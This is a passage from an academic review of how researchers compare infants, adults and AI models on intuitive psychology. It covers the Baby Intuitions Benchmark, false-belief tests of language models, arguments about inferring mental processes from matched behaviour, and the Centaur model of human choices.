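Adults made all these judgements, but some expectations about agents appear in the first year of life. Amanda Woodward showed infants of five and nine months a hand that repeatedly reached for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the left for the bear, although this was the more familiar movement. György Gergely and colleagues showed twelve-month-olds a small circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. When the obstacle was gone, the infants looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight across.

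Gergely and colleagues suggested that infants may expect an agent to reach its goal by the most efficient route that the surroundings allow. This idea explains such results without assuming that infants understand beliefs. The 2009 maze model is a mathematical version of it.

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, turned this research into a set of tests for both infants and machines. Simple shapes move around a grid, which the viewer sees from above. Each episode starts with eight short videos in which an agent behaves consistently, for instance by always going to the same one of two objects. A final video either fits that behaviour or doesn't, as in other violation-of-expectation tests. The unexpected ending usually looks more like the earlier videos than the expected one does, so a program can't pass just by reacting to visual novelty. The episodes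 test whether the viewer expects that:

- an agent's goal is an object, not a place;
- a new agent may have different preferences;
- an agent may settle for another object if it can't reach its favourite;
- an agent fetches a key only if a barrier blocks its way;
- an agent takes an efficient path.

Another benchmark, AGENT, appeared at about the same time. Its developers compared it with adults' judgements instead of infants' looks. AGENT also covers trade-offs between effort and reward, and tests whether a program can apply a principle in new circumstances (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*). For example, a program may learn from agents that save effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, and then have to judge agents that save effort by going through a hole in a barrier.

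Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the same BIB episodes to eleven-month-olds and three neural networks. In the main experiment, 58 infants watched the videos at home while an experimenter recorded their looking times over Zoom. The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending in two of the six tasks: when an agent went to a different object in the familiar place, and when a previously efficient agent took a needlessly long path. Both effects had also appeared in an experiment with 26 infants, though the object result was only just statistically significant in the main experiment.

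In the other four tasks, the infants showed no clear difference, possibly because of the videos. In earlier studies where infants understood the use of a tool, the tool was familiar or the infants had tried it first, but the key in BIB was new to them. Also, the new agent appeared only in the ending that was supposed to be unsurprising, and the infants may have looked longer at that ending just because the agent was new.

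The networks had trained on thousands of episodes of simpler behaviour in the same grid. Stojnić and colleagues measured surprise as the largest prediction error in any frame. By this measure, the inefficient path was surprising to all three networks. But none predicted that the agent would follow its preferred object to a new place. One predicted that it would return to the old place, and the other two did not clearly predict either.

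Overall, the networks matched the infants' looking times less well than a hypothetical model whose surprise score is always zero. But infants showed no clear difference in four of the six tasks, so a model that never predicts a difference was bound to do well. The networks' failure to link goals to objects is stronger evidence against them, because infants did have an expectation in that case.

### Solving the benchmark without matching infants

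A Bayesian model soon did much better on BIB. Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, combined inverse planning with learning about individual agents. Their model starts with uncertain estimates of which object each agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves, and updates them as it receives more videos.

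For example, suppose the model starts with a count of one for each of two objects, as if the agent had already chosen each once. If the agent then chooses the blue one eight times in a row, the probability that it will choose blue again is (1 + 8) / (2 + 8), or 0.9. For a new agent, the probability goes back to 0.5. If a wall surrounds the blue object, the model removes that object from the agent's options. The model's surprise score rises if its estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency changes sharply, or if it can't explain a movement well.

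The table compares how often the unexpected ending got the higher surprise score from the model and from three networks of the kind Stojnić and colleagues used. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Expectation | Did infants look longer? | Networks | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals are objects, not places | Yes | 26–48% | 99.7% |
| Agents take efficient paths | Yes | 93–99% | 94.9% |
| A new agent may have other preferences | No clear difference | 48–50% | 99.2% |
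| An agent may settle for another object | No clear difference | 74–82% | 99.7% |
| An agent uses a key only when necessary | No clear difference | 67–80% | 98.5% |

The Bayesian program performs too well to be a good model of the infants in this experiment. The benchmark's answer key comes from earlier studies of infants, and the infants who watched these videos followed it only in part. By Dupoux's criterion, a model of eleven-month-olds should do about as well as they do, so it should also fail where they fail. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored their model against the answer key, not against the infants' looking times. The infants may have all five expectations and have found some of the videos confusing, but then a model of their behaviour would have to include the confusion.

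The program's builders also gave it the position of every object, so it didn't have to find the objects in a video, and supplied the rules for moving, picking things up and using keys. The program supports the claim that an observer who can already pick out agents and objects, and who assumes that agents are roughly rational, can learn an agent's preferences from eight examples. It doesn't show how an infant comes to make that assumption.

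Later work has moved towards networks with less built-in knowledge. In *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, Hein and Diepold tested a video transformer, a newer type of network, on BIB. It matched infants' looking more closely than the earlier networks had, but still made errors of a different kind.

Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, tested whether one early concept makes others easier to learn. They trained two networks on short picture sequences in which an actor moves to one of two objects, and the objects then change places. An animate actor, such as a girl, next goes to the same object as before, while an inanimate one, such as a suitcase, goes to the same place. One network also received the label "animate" or "non-animate" with each actor, but was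 not told what the label meant. After 320 examples, it predicted every new case correctly, while the network without labels reached about 80 per cent. With new actors, the network with labels still scored 100 per cent, while the other scored 65 per cent.

So a learner who can already tell animate things from inanimate ones needs far fewer examples to learn how they behave. But in these pictures the label fully determined which rule applied, and the researchers supplied it. An infant has to work out what is animate from cues such as whether a thing moves by itself.

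### False beliefs and an uncertain target

BIB leaves out beliefs, and researchers are even less sure how well infants can reason about them. In one version of the classic false-belief test, Sally leaves a sandwich on a table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. Children are then asked where Sally will look for it. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will say on the table. Most children answer correctly only from about age four.

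In 2005, however, Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported signs of such an understanding in fifteen-month-olds. When a toy had moved without a person seeing it, the infants looked longer if she reached into its new location than if she reached into the old location. Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman offered a simpler explanation. Infants may associate the person, the toy and the place where they last saw the two together, and look longer at a new combination. The food-truck study used movement cues partly to test accounts based on simple associations, but all its participants were adults.

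Large attempts to replicate the infant findings, including work by ManyBabies, a collaboration in which many laboratories run the same study, did not clearly confirm them. This doesn't show that infants can't track false beliefs, since the test may be too demanding or too unreliable to reveal the ability. But it leaves modellers unsure whether a model of an infant should have it. If infants do track false beliefs, the model must be able to represent beliefs before it has any language. If they don't, a model with that ability is a poor model of an infant, even if it passes every false-belief test.

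Baker and colleagues left open at what age children can make the inferences in their model, and did not present it as a description of what infants know innately. Until the evidence from infants improves, it is safer to test a model of belief against four-year-olds' answers to questions about Sally than against how infants look at a screen.

### Learning about beliefs from language

If infants don't understand false beliefs, children must come to understand them later, possibly through language. People often talk about what others think, know and want, and a child might learn from such talk that a person can be wrong. Language models offer a way to test whether language alone is enough, because the early ones were trained only on text, without visual examples of people acting on false beliefs.

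In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues gave false-belief stories to people and to GPT-3, a language model from 2020. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-3 failed to match or explain people's behaviour. It had trained on far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime, so for a system of that design, even that much language was not enough to match people's behaviour.

Its successors soon did better. In a 2024 study by Michal Kosinski, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of a set of false-belief tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do. That year, James Strachan and colleagues reported that GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

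In 2023, Tomer Ullman found that small changes to a story could make the models of the time answer wrongly. In one of the original stories, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but can't see inside, and the models correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, Sam could see the popcorn, but the models still predicted that she would believe the label.

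Such failures don't clearly show that the models had only learned what false-belief stories usually look like, though many people took them as proof. Strachan and colleagues later gave altered stories to people, who also did worse on them, though not as badly as the models. A reader may fail because she doesn't think about what "transparent" implies, which is a lapse in naive physics rather than naive psychology. Hu and colleagues add that a story's wording can mislead readers. If a story mentions that Sam can't smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may suspect that these details matter and conclude that Sam must rely on the label.

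### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about whether language models have a theory of mind largely because they mean different things by the term. Some mean the ability to give the same answers as people, while others mean the process by which people reach those answers. This is the distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Researchers reporting positive results have mostly compared answers, while those reporting negative results have used altered stories to argue that the process differs, so both could be right.

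Hu and colleagues prefer to test the process that produces an answer, because testing only answers can mislead. They give the example of a program that looks up products in a table. Whenever it gets one wrong, its developers add the correct answer, so its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. A company that updates its language model with the latest test stories could create the same illusion of progress. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models whose weights are public and fixed.

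A model may also use shortcuts unrelated to the test itself. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is out. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would reveal the shortcut.

It is also hard to require that a model use the same process as people, because psychologists don't agree on what that process is. People might use inverse planning, but they might instead imagine what they would do in the other person's position, or react directly to visible cues. In the food-truck study, such cues predicted judgements of belief as well as inverse planning did. A language model that doesn't use inverse planning may therefore still be doing what people do. The altered stories at least provide a test that doesn't depend on settling this dispute, as long as people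 take it too.

### Reporting a belief and acting on it

A language model's training text contains many examples of people acting on their beliefs, and probably the standard tests as well, so a model might pass those tests by imitation. To make imitation harder, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) introduces a game in which a model has to act on what others believe instead of describing it.

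The model plays on a team. It reads a description of people who enter and leave a room while others move objects between containers, then learns which player will have to name the contents of a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team one point. Before the player answers, the model can tell or ask a player something for a half-point penalty, or pass without penalty. If its teammate has to answer and was out of the room when someone replaced an apple with a ball, the model should tell him. If he saw the swap, telling him loses half a point and doesn't help.

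Ackerman tested 28 models. Without written reasoning, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some recent models did as well as people at recognising what a teammate knew, although the comparison group was only ten people. No model could reliably tell when it had itself missed something while out of the room. With written reasoning, the best models were nearly perfect on every part of the game.

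Without written reasoning, capable models chose correctly in only 64 per cent of the cases that depended on whether a teammate's belief was true or false. Always choosing the same action would have given 50 per cent. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, the models chose correctly 97 per cent of the time. When he kept the story but asked six models directly about a teammate's false belief, instead of having them choose an action, they averaged 99.7 per cent. So the models could follow the rules of the game and report a false belief when asked, but had trouble extracting from the story who knew what in a form they could use to choose an action.

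He also made the stories harder in different ways. For models that answered without written reasoning, extra events that didn't change what anyone knew had no consistent effect, but extra changes in what the players knew lowered the models' scores. This suggests that the models kept some record of the players' knowledge, instead of just reacting to the general form of the story. The result is evidence about how the models reach their answers, but it doesn't show that people reach theirs the same way.

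*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models as agents in a simulated house. Each agent knew things the others didn't, could enter only some rooms, and could send only a few messages. On the harder half of the 300 tasks, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although they correctly answered an average of 45 per cent of the questions about what their partners knew. The researchers conclude that models can report what others know but can't reliably use it.

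Those two figures exaggerate the gap, because one requires three successes in a row and the other is an average. But the gap remains if both are averages. On the harder tasks, Gemini-Pro succeeded in 7 per cent of its attempts and answered 63 per cent of the questions correctly. More seriously, the program that wrote the harder tasks worked mainly from examples that leading models had failed, so low scores were to be expected. On the standard tasks, the gap was reversed, and the same model succeeded in 39 per cent of its attempts but answered only 28 per cent of the questions correctly. The results therefore don't support a general rule that models are better at reporting beliefs than at acting on them.

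The newest OpenAI model in both studies was GPT-5.4. Companies have since released stronger models, which may score higher, but higher scores would not tell us much more about how children learn. Language models can already answer ordinary false-belief questions, so their training is enough for that. But this training includes far more words than a child hears, and probably many versions of the Sally story. It also includes more than exposure to language, because developers train the models further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Max van Duijn and colleagues found in 2023 that models with this further training could outperform children aged seven to ten on harder tests of this kind, and suggested that rewarding cooperative answers may itself teach a model to take account of what others think.

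A better test of learning from language would use a network trained on about as many words as a child encounters, as in the BabyLM competition, with all false-belief tests removed from the text. Researchers could give the network and four-year-olds the same stories, including some with transparent containers, and compare their mistakes. If the network passed, this would show that the amount of language a child encounters contains enough information to learn that people can be wrong.

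## When a match with people supports a claim about the mind

Suppose that a network trained on a child's share of language answered questions about Sally just as four-year-olds do. It would be tempting to conclude that the network thinks about beliefs as children do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine inferences of this kind in research that compares neural networks with people and brains. They write the reasoning out as a logical argument:

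- If a model's results correlate with human behaviour or brain activity, the model does what humans do.
- This model's results correlate with human data.
- Therefore, this model does what humans do.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But anyone who accepts the first premise must also accept that if a model doesn't do what humans do, its results don't correlate with human data. Researchers don't reason that way. A network may classify ordinary photographs much as people do, then label a panda "gibbon" after a change to the picture that nobody can see. Researchers usually respond that the network needs different training or an extra component, or look for something humanlike in the mistake. They still count its success on ordinary photographs in its favour. Yet such a network is a counterexample to the first premise, because its results correlate with human data even though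 it doesn't do what humans do.

Guest and Martin think the premise has the relation backwards. If a model does what humans do, we can reasonably expect its results to correlate with human data, but a correlation does not prove that the model does what humans do. Inferring that it does is the fallacy of *affirming the consequent*. An example is "If it rained, the street is wet. The street is wet, so it rained," which is invalid because someone may have washed the street.

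They illustrate the mistake with two clocks that have the same face. Both show the time, one by clockwork and the other digitally. The clockwork one needs winding, but it would be silly to infer that the digital one does too. Inferences from one case to another are sometimes sound, depending on the subject. A chemist who melts one sample of an element can predict the melting point of every other sample, because an element is the same throughout. She can't do this with wax, which may be a mixture of different substances. Likewise, to infer a process from a match in behaviour, a researcher needs some reason to think that different processes would not have produced the same match.

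### The same answers from different machines

Two boxes each have a button and a lamp. One box stores a bit that flips at each press, and its lamp is on when the bit is 1. The other counts presses from 0 to 3 and then starts again at 0, and its lamp is on when the count is odd. If both start at 0, their lamps always agree after the same number of presses, although the first box has two internal states and the second has four. Nobody can tell the boxes apart just by pressing the buttons and watching the lamps.

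Most rivals do behave differently at some point, but an experiment may end before the difference appears. In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proved that for any machine with finitely many internal states, and any finite experiment on it, other machines would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in another. For example, a third box might match the first two for a thousand presses and then leave its lamp off for good.

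Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a numerical example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer receives the numbers 1 to 5 and returns each one unchanged. The obvious guess is that it repeats its input, but when it receives 6, it returns 126. Its rule is

output = (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*

The long product is zero for the first five numbers and 120 for the sixth.

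Moore also showed that a finite test is enough if the number of states is limited. If two machines have at most *n* states each and ever behave differently, some sequence of no more than 2*n* − 1 inputs will show the difference. For boxes with one button and at most ten states, 19 presses are enough. With two buttons there are 2^19, or 524,288, sequences of that length, and the experimenter may have to try them all, resetting the box each time. Even then she learns only how the box behaves. To rule out the box that counts to four, she must already know that there are fewer than four states, which is a fact about the inside of the box.

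A limit of this kind is no practical help with people, because a device with just 300 on-off switches can be in about 10^90 states, and a brain has billions of neurons. Researchers who expect a model to keep matching people therefore rely on a further assumption, such as that human behaviour doesn't change abruptly just outside the range they tested.

### Pictures or descriptions

A dispute about mental images in the 1970s raised the same problem for theories of human thought. When someone pictures a letter, she may be using an inner representation laid out like a picture, or she may be using *propositions*, abstract statements such as "a straight line joins point 1 to point 3". In 1973, Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people tilted letters and asked whether each was normal or a mirror image. People took longer the further the letter was from upright, as if they were turning a picture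 in their heads. Pylyshyn (1979) quotes the psychologist Fred Attneave, who thought such results put it "beyond any reasonable doubt" that the representation passes through all the positions in between. Attneave couldn't imagine how to explain this without a picture-like medium.

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, proved that a theory based on propositions can make the same predictions. He divides an image theory into three parts. A process *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as an image, *T* transforms the image, and *D* uses the result to produce a response. Suppose that a function *f* translates images into descriptions and never gives two images the same description, so that its inverse, *f*⁻¹, can translate them back. The description theory then uses these processes:

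*E*\*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*))

*T*\*(*x*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*x*)))

*D*\*(*x*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*x*))

When the three run in order, each translation back cancels the translation before it:

*D*\*(*T*\*(*E*\*(*S*))) = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*)))

Both theories therefore predict the same response to every stimulus. The same construction also lets an image theory mimic a description theory.

Reaction times need not reveal the extra translating, because the formula specifies only what each process must achieve, and there is often a simpler way to achieve it. In Anderson's example, the image model stores a tilted letter as a grid of ones and zeros and turns the grid a little at each step. The description model stores a list of lines together with the letter's angle, and reduces the angle a little at each step. If a step is 10 degrees, both models need six steps for a letter tilted by 60 degrees and twelve for one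 tilted by 120. Changing the angle gradually may seem arbitrary, since the description model could set it to zero at once, but Anderson replies that it is just as arbitrary to assume that an inner picture turns slowly. The reaction times support a gradual change of orientation, which both models share, but they do not support one format over the other.

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem doesn't support Anderson's conclusions. He denied that an invertible function always connects the states of rival theories, and argued that different representations can lead to different performance. The proof does depend on such a function, as Anderson himself had stated, though he thought that a complete enough description would meet this condition. Suppose a theory describes a pattern only as "about twenty dots". Many arrangements then share one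 description, and a person who notices that a single dot has moved refutes the theory. Anderson's result therefore implies that performance can't refute the use of propositions in general, but it can still refute some particular theories that use them.

Anderson also looked for criteria other than behaviour. A single kind of representation for everything would be simpler, but several kinds would be more efficient, because a computer handles pictures faster as grids than as lists. Recordings from the brain could in principle show which the mind uses, but his evidence was indirect. For example, the right half of the brain is better at some spatial tasks, but it might have special procedures for those tasks rather than special pictures.

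### Finding the basic steps

Zenon Pylyshyn agreed that a description model could produce the same reaction times, but thought researchers could still narrow down the process. *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his 1984 book *Computation and Cognition*, concerns the mind's *functional architecture*, his term for the operations it performs in a single step, without further reasoning, and the resources they use. Some computers can retrieve an item by its name in one step, but one that stores everything on a long tape has to search for it. A program can therefore be a good account of a person's thinking only if its basic steps are also basic for that person. Anderson's mimic succeeds because the theorist can choose convenient basic steps for each task, so Pylyshyn wanted independent evidence for them.

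One of his criteria is *complexity equivalence*. As a problem gets harder, the model's steps should increase as a person's time or effort does. Buller describes a well-known 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg. People saw a list of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds. Two seconds later, they saw a single digit and had to say whether it had been on the list. They took longer to answer when the list was longer, which suggests that they didn't find the digit in a single step. The digit's position in the list made no difference, which suggests that they kept searching after they found it. If each comparison took 40 milliseconds, a search that stopped on success would take 40 milliseconds for the first digit of six and 240 for the last, while a search that always covered the whole list would take 240 for both.

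Buller uses this result to warn against choosing the theory that describes the most efficient process, since stopping early would have saved time. A different process could also produce the same result. Anderson cites James Townsend's work on how hard it is to tell whether people make comparisons one at a time or all at once, because simultaneous comparisons may slow each other down as the list grows.

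Pylyshyn's other criterion is *cognitive impenetrability*. A basic operation may change when a person is tired or has drunk coffee, but it must not change in a way that only her beliefs or desires can explain. If people turned an imagined letter more slowly after an experimenter told them it was made of lead, their knowledge about heavy things would be influencing the rotation. The rotation then couldn't be a fixed property of a picture-like medium, and a theory would have to explain it in terms of smaller steps.

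Both criteria can show that an operation is not basic, but neither can show that a researcher has found the smallest steps. The same is true of the thinking-aloud method that Newell and Simon used. If a person reports an intermediate step, the operation is probably not basic, but someone who reports none may have failed to notice one.

Errors can also reveal the steps a person follows. In the late 1970s, John Seely Brown and Richard Burton built a model called BUGGY to explain the mistakes children make in subtraction. Many mistakes that look careless follow a rule. For example, a child who works out 52 − 37 as 25 may be taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. If so, she should also get 45 for 81 − 46. A model that produces only correct answers can't predict these mistakes, and few rival procedures would produce both.

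Such evidence can't refute Anderson's proof, but it makes mimicry harder. Suppose the box that counts to four takes slightly longer to return to 0, so that every fourth press is slow. To copy this, the designer of the one-bit box must add a delay at every fourth press, which requires the box to count to four in some way. The more kinds of data a mimic has to match, the more of the original's structure it must have, though it may hold that structure in a different format.

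### Degrees of support

The main reply to Guest and Martin is that scientists seldom claim to have proved a theory. They treat a successful prediction as evidence for the theory, and that evidence can be strong or weak. If a confirmed prediction could never count in a theory's favor, no experiment could support a theory. Guest and Martin acknowledge that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as affirming the consequent. The useful question is then how much a given match should raise a researcher's confidence in the theory.

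Bayes' rule gives the answer. Suppose that, before the test, a researcher thinks there is a 0.2 probability that the model and people share a process. If they do, the model will match people's answers with probability 0.9. The test is easy, so even a model with a different process would match with probability 0.6. After a match, the probability of a shared process is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

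Now suppose that a model with a different process would match with a probability of only 0.1. The same success then raises the probability much further:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The model performed equally well in both cases. The difference comes entirely from how its rivals would have done. The same sums can be done for a failure:

| Chance that a different process would match | After a match | After a failure |
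|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 27% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 3% |

Failing an easy test is therefore much stronger evidence against a shared process than passing it is for one. This makes Guest and Martin's complaint precise. If a researcher counts a success on an easy test as support, which should raise her confidence in a shared process from 20 to 27 per cent, she can't ignore a failure on the same test, which should lower it to 6 per cent.

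Easy matches can add up, but only if they are independent. Five independent ones would raise the probability from 20 to about 65 per cent. Matches on five sets of ordinary photographs would raise it much less, because a network that classifies animals by their fur could succeed on all five.

The most important number is the chance that a model would match people without sharing their process, and it is also the hardest to know. The best way to estimate it is to run rival models on the same test. In Baker and colleagues' food-truck study, inverse planning clearly beat a model based on simple movement cues at matching people's judgements about the hidden carts, but not their judgements about belief. Its success with the carts is therefore better evidence about process than its success with beliefs. Buller similarly assumes that data are relevant to a choice between theories only if they favour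 at least one of them over another.

A researcher can also become too confident in her model after a match if she ignores explanations that nobody has thought of. Suppose she considers only her model and one competitor, and thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the probability of a match is 0.9 if her model is right and 0.1 if the competitor is, a match raises her model's probability from 0.5 to 0.9. But if she had given each model a probability of 0.2 and left 0.6 for unknown processes, which would produce a match with probability 0.6, her model's probability would rise to only about 0.32. Guest and Martin similarly argue that inference to the best explanation works only if some of the available explanations are good.

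Flexible models make the problem worse. Guest and Martin quote the psychologist Dominic Massaro, who complained in 1988 that a single neural network could simulate results that imply "mutually exclusive psychological processes". If a network can be trained to match either result, matching the one people produce is little evidence that the mind works the same way.

### When a rival learns the same trick

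The debate about symbols shows how old evidence can weaken when a new rival explanation appears. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A system that combines symbols by rules has this ability automatically, but the neural networks of the time did not. People can also produce endless new sentences and learn a rule from a few examples. These abilities seemed to show that the mind works with symbols.

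Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks now show all three abilities well enough to undermine this inference. One reason is *meta-learning*, which means training a network on a long series of small learning problems so that it gets better at learning from few examples. A network trained this way can learn the rules of a new artificial language from a small sample. It can also match people's behaviour better than a purely symbolic system, because people don't always follow the rules. For example, both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion conflicts with knowledge about the world.

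Systems without symbols can now produce these abilities, which they once seemed unable to explain, so in Bayesian terms the probability of seeing the abilities without symbols has gone up. Suppose someone in 1988 thought the mind was as likely as not to use symbols, and put the probability of such behaviour at 0.9 with symbols and 0.1 without. Observing the behaviour in people would have made her 90 per cent confident in symbols. If she now raises the 0.1 to 0.7, the same behaviour justifies only 56 per cent confidence.

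This doesn't show that human thought works without symbols. Griffiths and colleagues point out that the successful networks learned from language, computer code and mathematics, which all have symbolic structure. Symbols may therefore still describe the problem that minds solve, at Marr's computational level. A network might also have developed something like an internal symbol system. Researchers have found groups of components in language models that copy items regardless of what the items are, which is a step towards handling symbols. Networks trained on roughly what a child hears or sees have not yet shown strong symbolic abilities, so the rival explanation has been shown to work only for a learner with far more data than a child.

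Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, draws a similarly modest conclusion about learning. Associationists hold that people learn by gradually adjusting connections in response to experience. Critics long objected that this process was too limited to explain human thought, and as late as 2002 the philosopher Peter Carruthers wrote that there were principled reasons why neural networks couldn't explain structured thinking. The success of neural networks removes that objection, but Rothschild leaves it to developmental psychology and neuroscience to establish whether people learn this way.

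### What each claim needs

A sufficiency claim is the easiest to support because it doesn't concern the target's inner workings. The digital clock shows that a circuit is enough to tell the time, whatever is inside other clocks. The claim can therefore hold even if many other processes could produce the same behavior, but it depends on an accurate description of the starting design and the input. The input must match what the target really gets, in kind and amount. The builders must also list everything they supplied, including the architecture, any ready-made knowledge such as ADEPT's physics engine, the number of passes through the data and any setting they adjusted to match people's behavior. The test must also require the ability, which the original IntPhys clips did not.

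To support a claim about the process the mind uses, researchers need results that would be unlikely if the process were different. Griffiths and colleagues recommend comparing people and networks on their errors, reaction times, uncertainty and what they can put into words, as well as on accuracy. Researchers should also run rival models on the same tests and tune them as much as the model they favour. Otherwise, the favoured model may do better because its builders worked on it longer.

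Interventions are especially useful because they separate things that normally occur together. In a network, a researcher can change the internal vectors directly and see whether the answer changes as her theory predicts. This is rarely practical in people, but she can give them a second task that interferes with the first. If people judge whether a tower of blocks is stable by imagining it falling, then following a moving dot at the same time should disturb them more than repeating a word. If they use a rule about the tower's shape, the dot should disturb them less. A model would support the claim about the process people use if interfering with the corresponding part of the model had the same effect.

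Before making a mechanism claim, a researcher must say which part of the model corresponds to which part of the target. A correlation with brain activity is not enough to establish this, because two quantities that both drift over time will often correlate by accident. Guest and Martin cite Guido Meijer's 2021 warning, in which the activity of neurons in mice correlated with the price of a cryptocurrency. Nor is it enough that deep networks and the brain both transform their inputs nonlinearly, because this is true of any brain process and explains none of them. The parts must also interact in the same way. If the delay in the electronic ear of Webb's robot corresponds to the tube between a cricket's ears, blocking the tube should spoil the cricket's sense of direction much as disconnecting the delay would spoil the robot's.

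### What a failure shows

No theory of the mind makes predictions by itself. To get a program running, its builders add details, choose training data, and write an interface that turns its internal states into answers. If the program fails to match people, the theory or at least one of these additions is at fault, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine thesis*, and Guest and Martin cite it when they urge modellers to keep track of how theory and data are related.

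How strongly a failure to match people counts against a theory depends on how well researchers have checked everything else in the program. Suppose a theory has a 60 per cent chance of being right and the added details have an independent chance of 50 per cent. Assume for simplicity that the program matches people only if both are right. The probability that it fails is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. The probability that the theory is right but the details are wrong is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. After a failure, the theory's chance of being right is therefore 0.3 / 0.7, or 43 per cent. If the details were 95 per cent certain, the same failure would reduce that chance to 7 per cent. Testing the added details separately therefore also makes the theory easier to refute.

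Changing one element of a system at a time can show what causes a failure. Geirhos and colleagues stopped networks from mistaking a cat with elephant skin for an elephant by changing only the training pictures, so that failure was evidence about the training. ADEPT's failure with the ball and the wall came from the way it measured distance, so it was hardly evidence against simulation. If a failure persists through many changes of training and detail, the theory becomes the most likely cause.

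What a failure shows also depends on the claim being tested. If a network fails to learn solidity from children's video, then that design and that video are not enough, provided the training ran properly, but another design might still learn it. A failure counts more heavily against a claim about process. If a model of subtraction never makes the errors that a particular child makes repeatedly, it is probably not using her procedure, even if it gets all the other answers right.

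Anderson thought that researchers should usually respond to a failed prediction by modifying the theory, because any theory of the mind will be wrong in many respects. They should abandon it when a rival explains the data much more simply. This advice is sensible, but it could excuse any failure if nothing limits the modifications. A modification is justified when it also predicts something new. For example, suppose researchers explain a network's errors on altered photographs by the sharpness of its vision. Blurring its input should then remove those errors and leave ones that people share, which is roughly what Elsayed and colleagues found.

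Anderson also found his proof partly reassuring, because behavioural experiments can still refute theories they can't tell apart. If two theories make identical predictions, an experiment that refutes one also refutes the other.

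## Getting from accurate prediction to an explanation

Most working models of the mind cover one ability and start from a theory of it. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started from data instead. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a language model they trained further to predict what people will do next in psychology experiments.

Researchers built a dataset called Psych-101 from 10.7 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments, mostly on learning and decision-making. They rewrote every experiment as text. In one experiment, a participant repeatedly chooses between two slot machines without knowing how often each pays. The text gives the instructions, then lists each choice and its payout in order.

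They began with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They kept these weights fixed and added a small correction to each layer. Where Llama multiplies an incoming vector *X* by a table of weights *W*, Centaur calculates

*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

*L*₁ is a tall table with eight columns, *L*₂ is a wide one with eight rows, and *α* sets the size of the correction. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million weights, while the two small tables together contain 128,000. Training adjusted only the added weights, which amount to 0.15 per cent of the number in Llama. It penalised only errors in predicting people's choices, not errors in predicting the instructions or payouts.

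Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. At each turn, it received the participant's real choices so far and gave a probability to every possible next choice. The score was the average of

−ln P(the choice the person made)

so lower is better, and giving two options equal chances scores 0.69. Centaur averaged 0.44, and Llama without the extra training averaged 0.58. Specialised models from psychology, such as models of how people learn from rewards, averaged 0.56. In other words, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to what people went on to do, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. It beat them in all but one experiment.

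The comparison somewhat favoured Centaur, because each specialised model had to use the same settings for every participant. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists typically fit such models to each person separately.

Centaur also predicted choices reasonably well in some experiments that were not in its training data. Psych-101 includes a game in which players choose spaceships that fly to planets in search of treasure. In a version with flying carpets, Centaur scored 0.51 and a specialised model 0.61 (lower is better). In a game with three slot machines, Centaur scored 0.42 and its competitor 0.98, but the competitor was weak, since giving the three options equal probability would score 1.10. On logic questions based on a law-school admission test, Centaur scored 1.65, an improvement on Llama's 1.92. This is not evidence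 of good prediction, because questions in that test normally have five options, and giving each the same probability would score 1.61.

Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment researchers can put into words. They consider such a model a first step towards a unified theory of cognition, and they leave the task of turning it into a theory for future work.

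### Conditions no person could match

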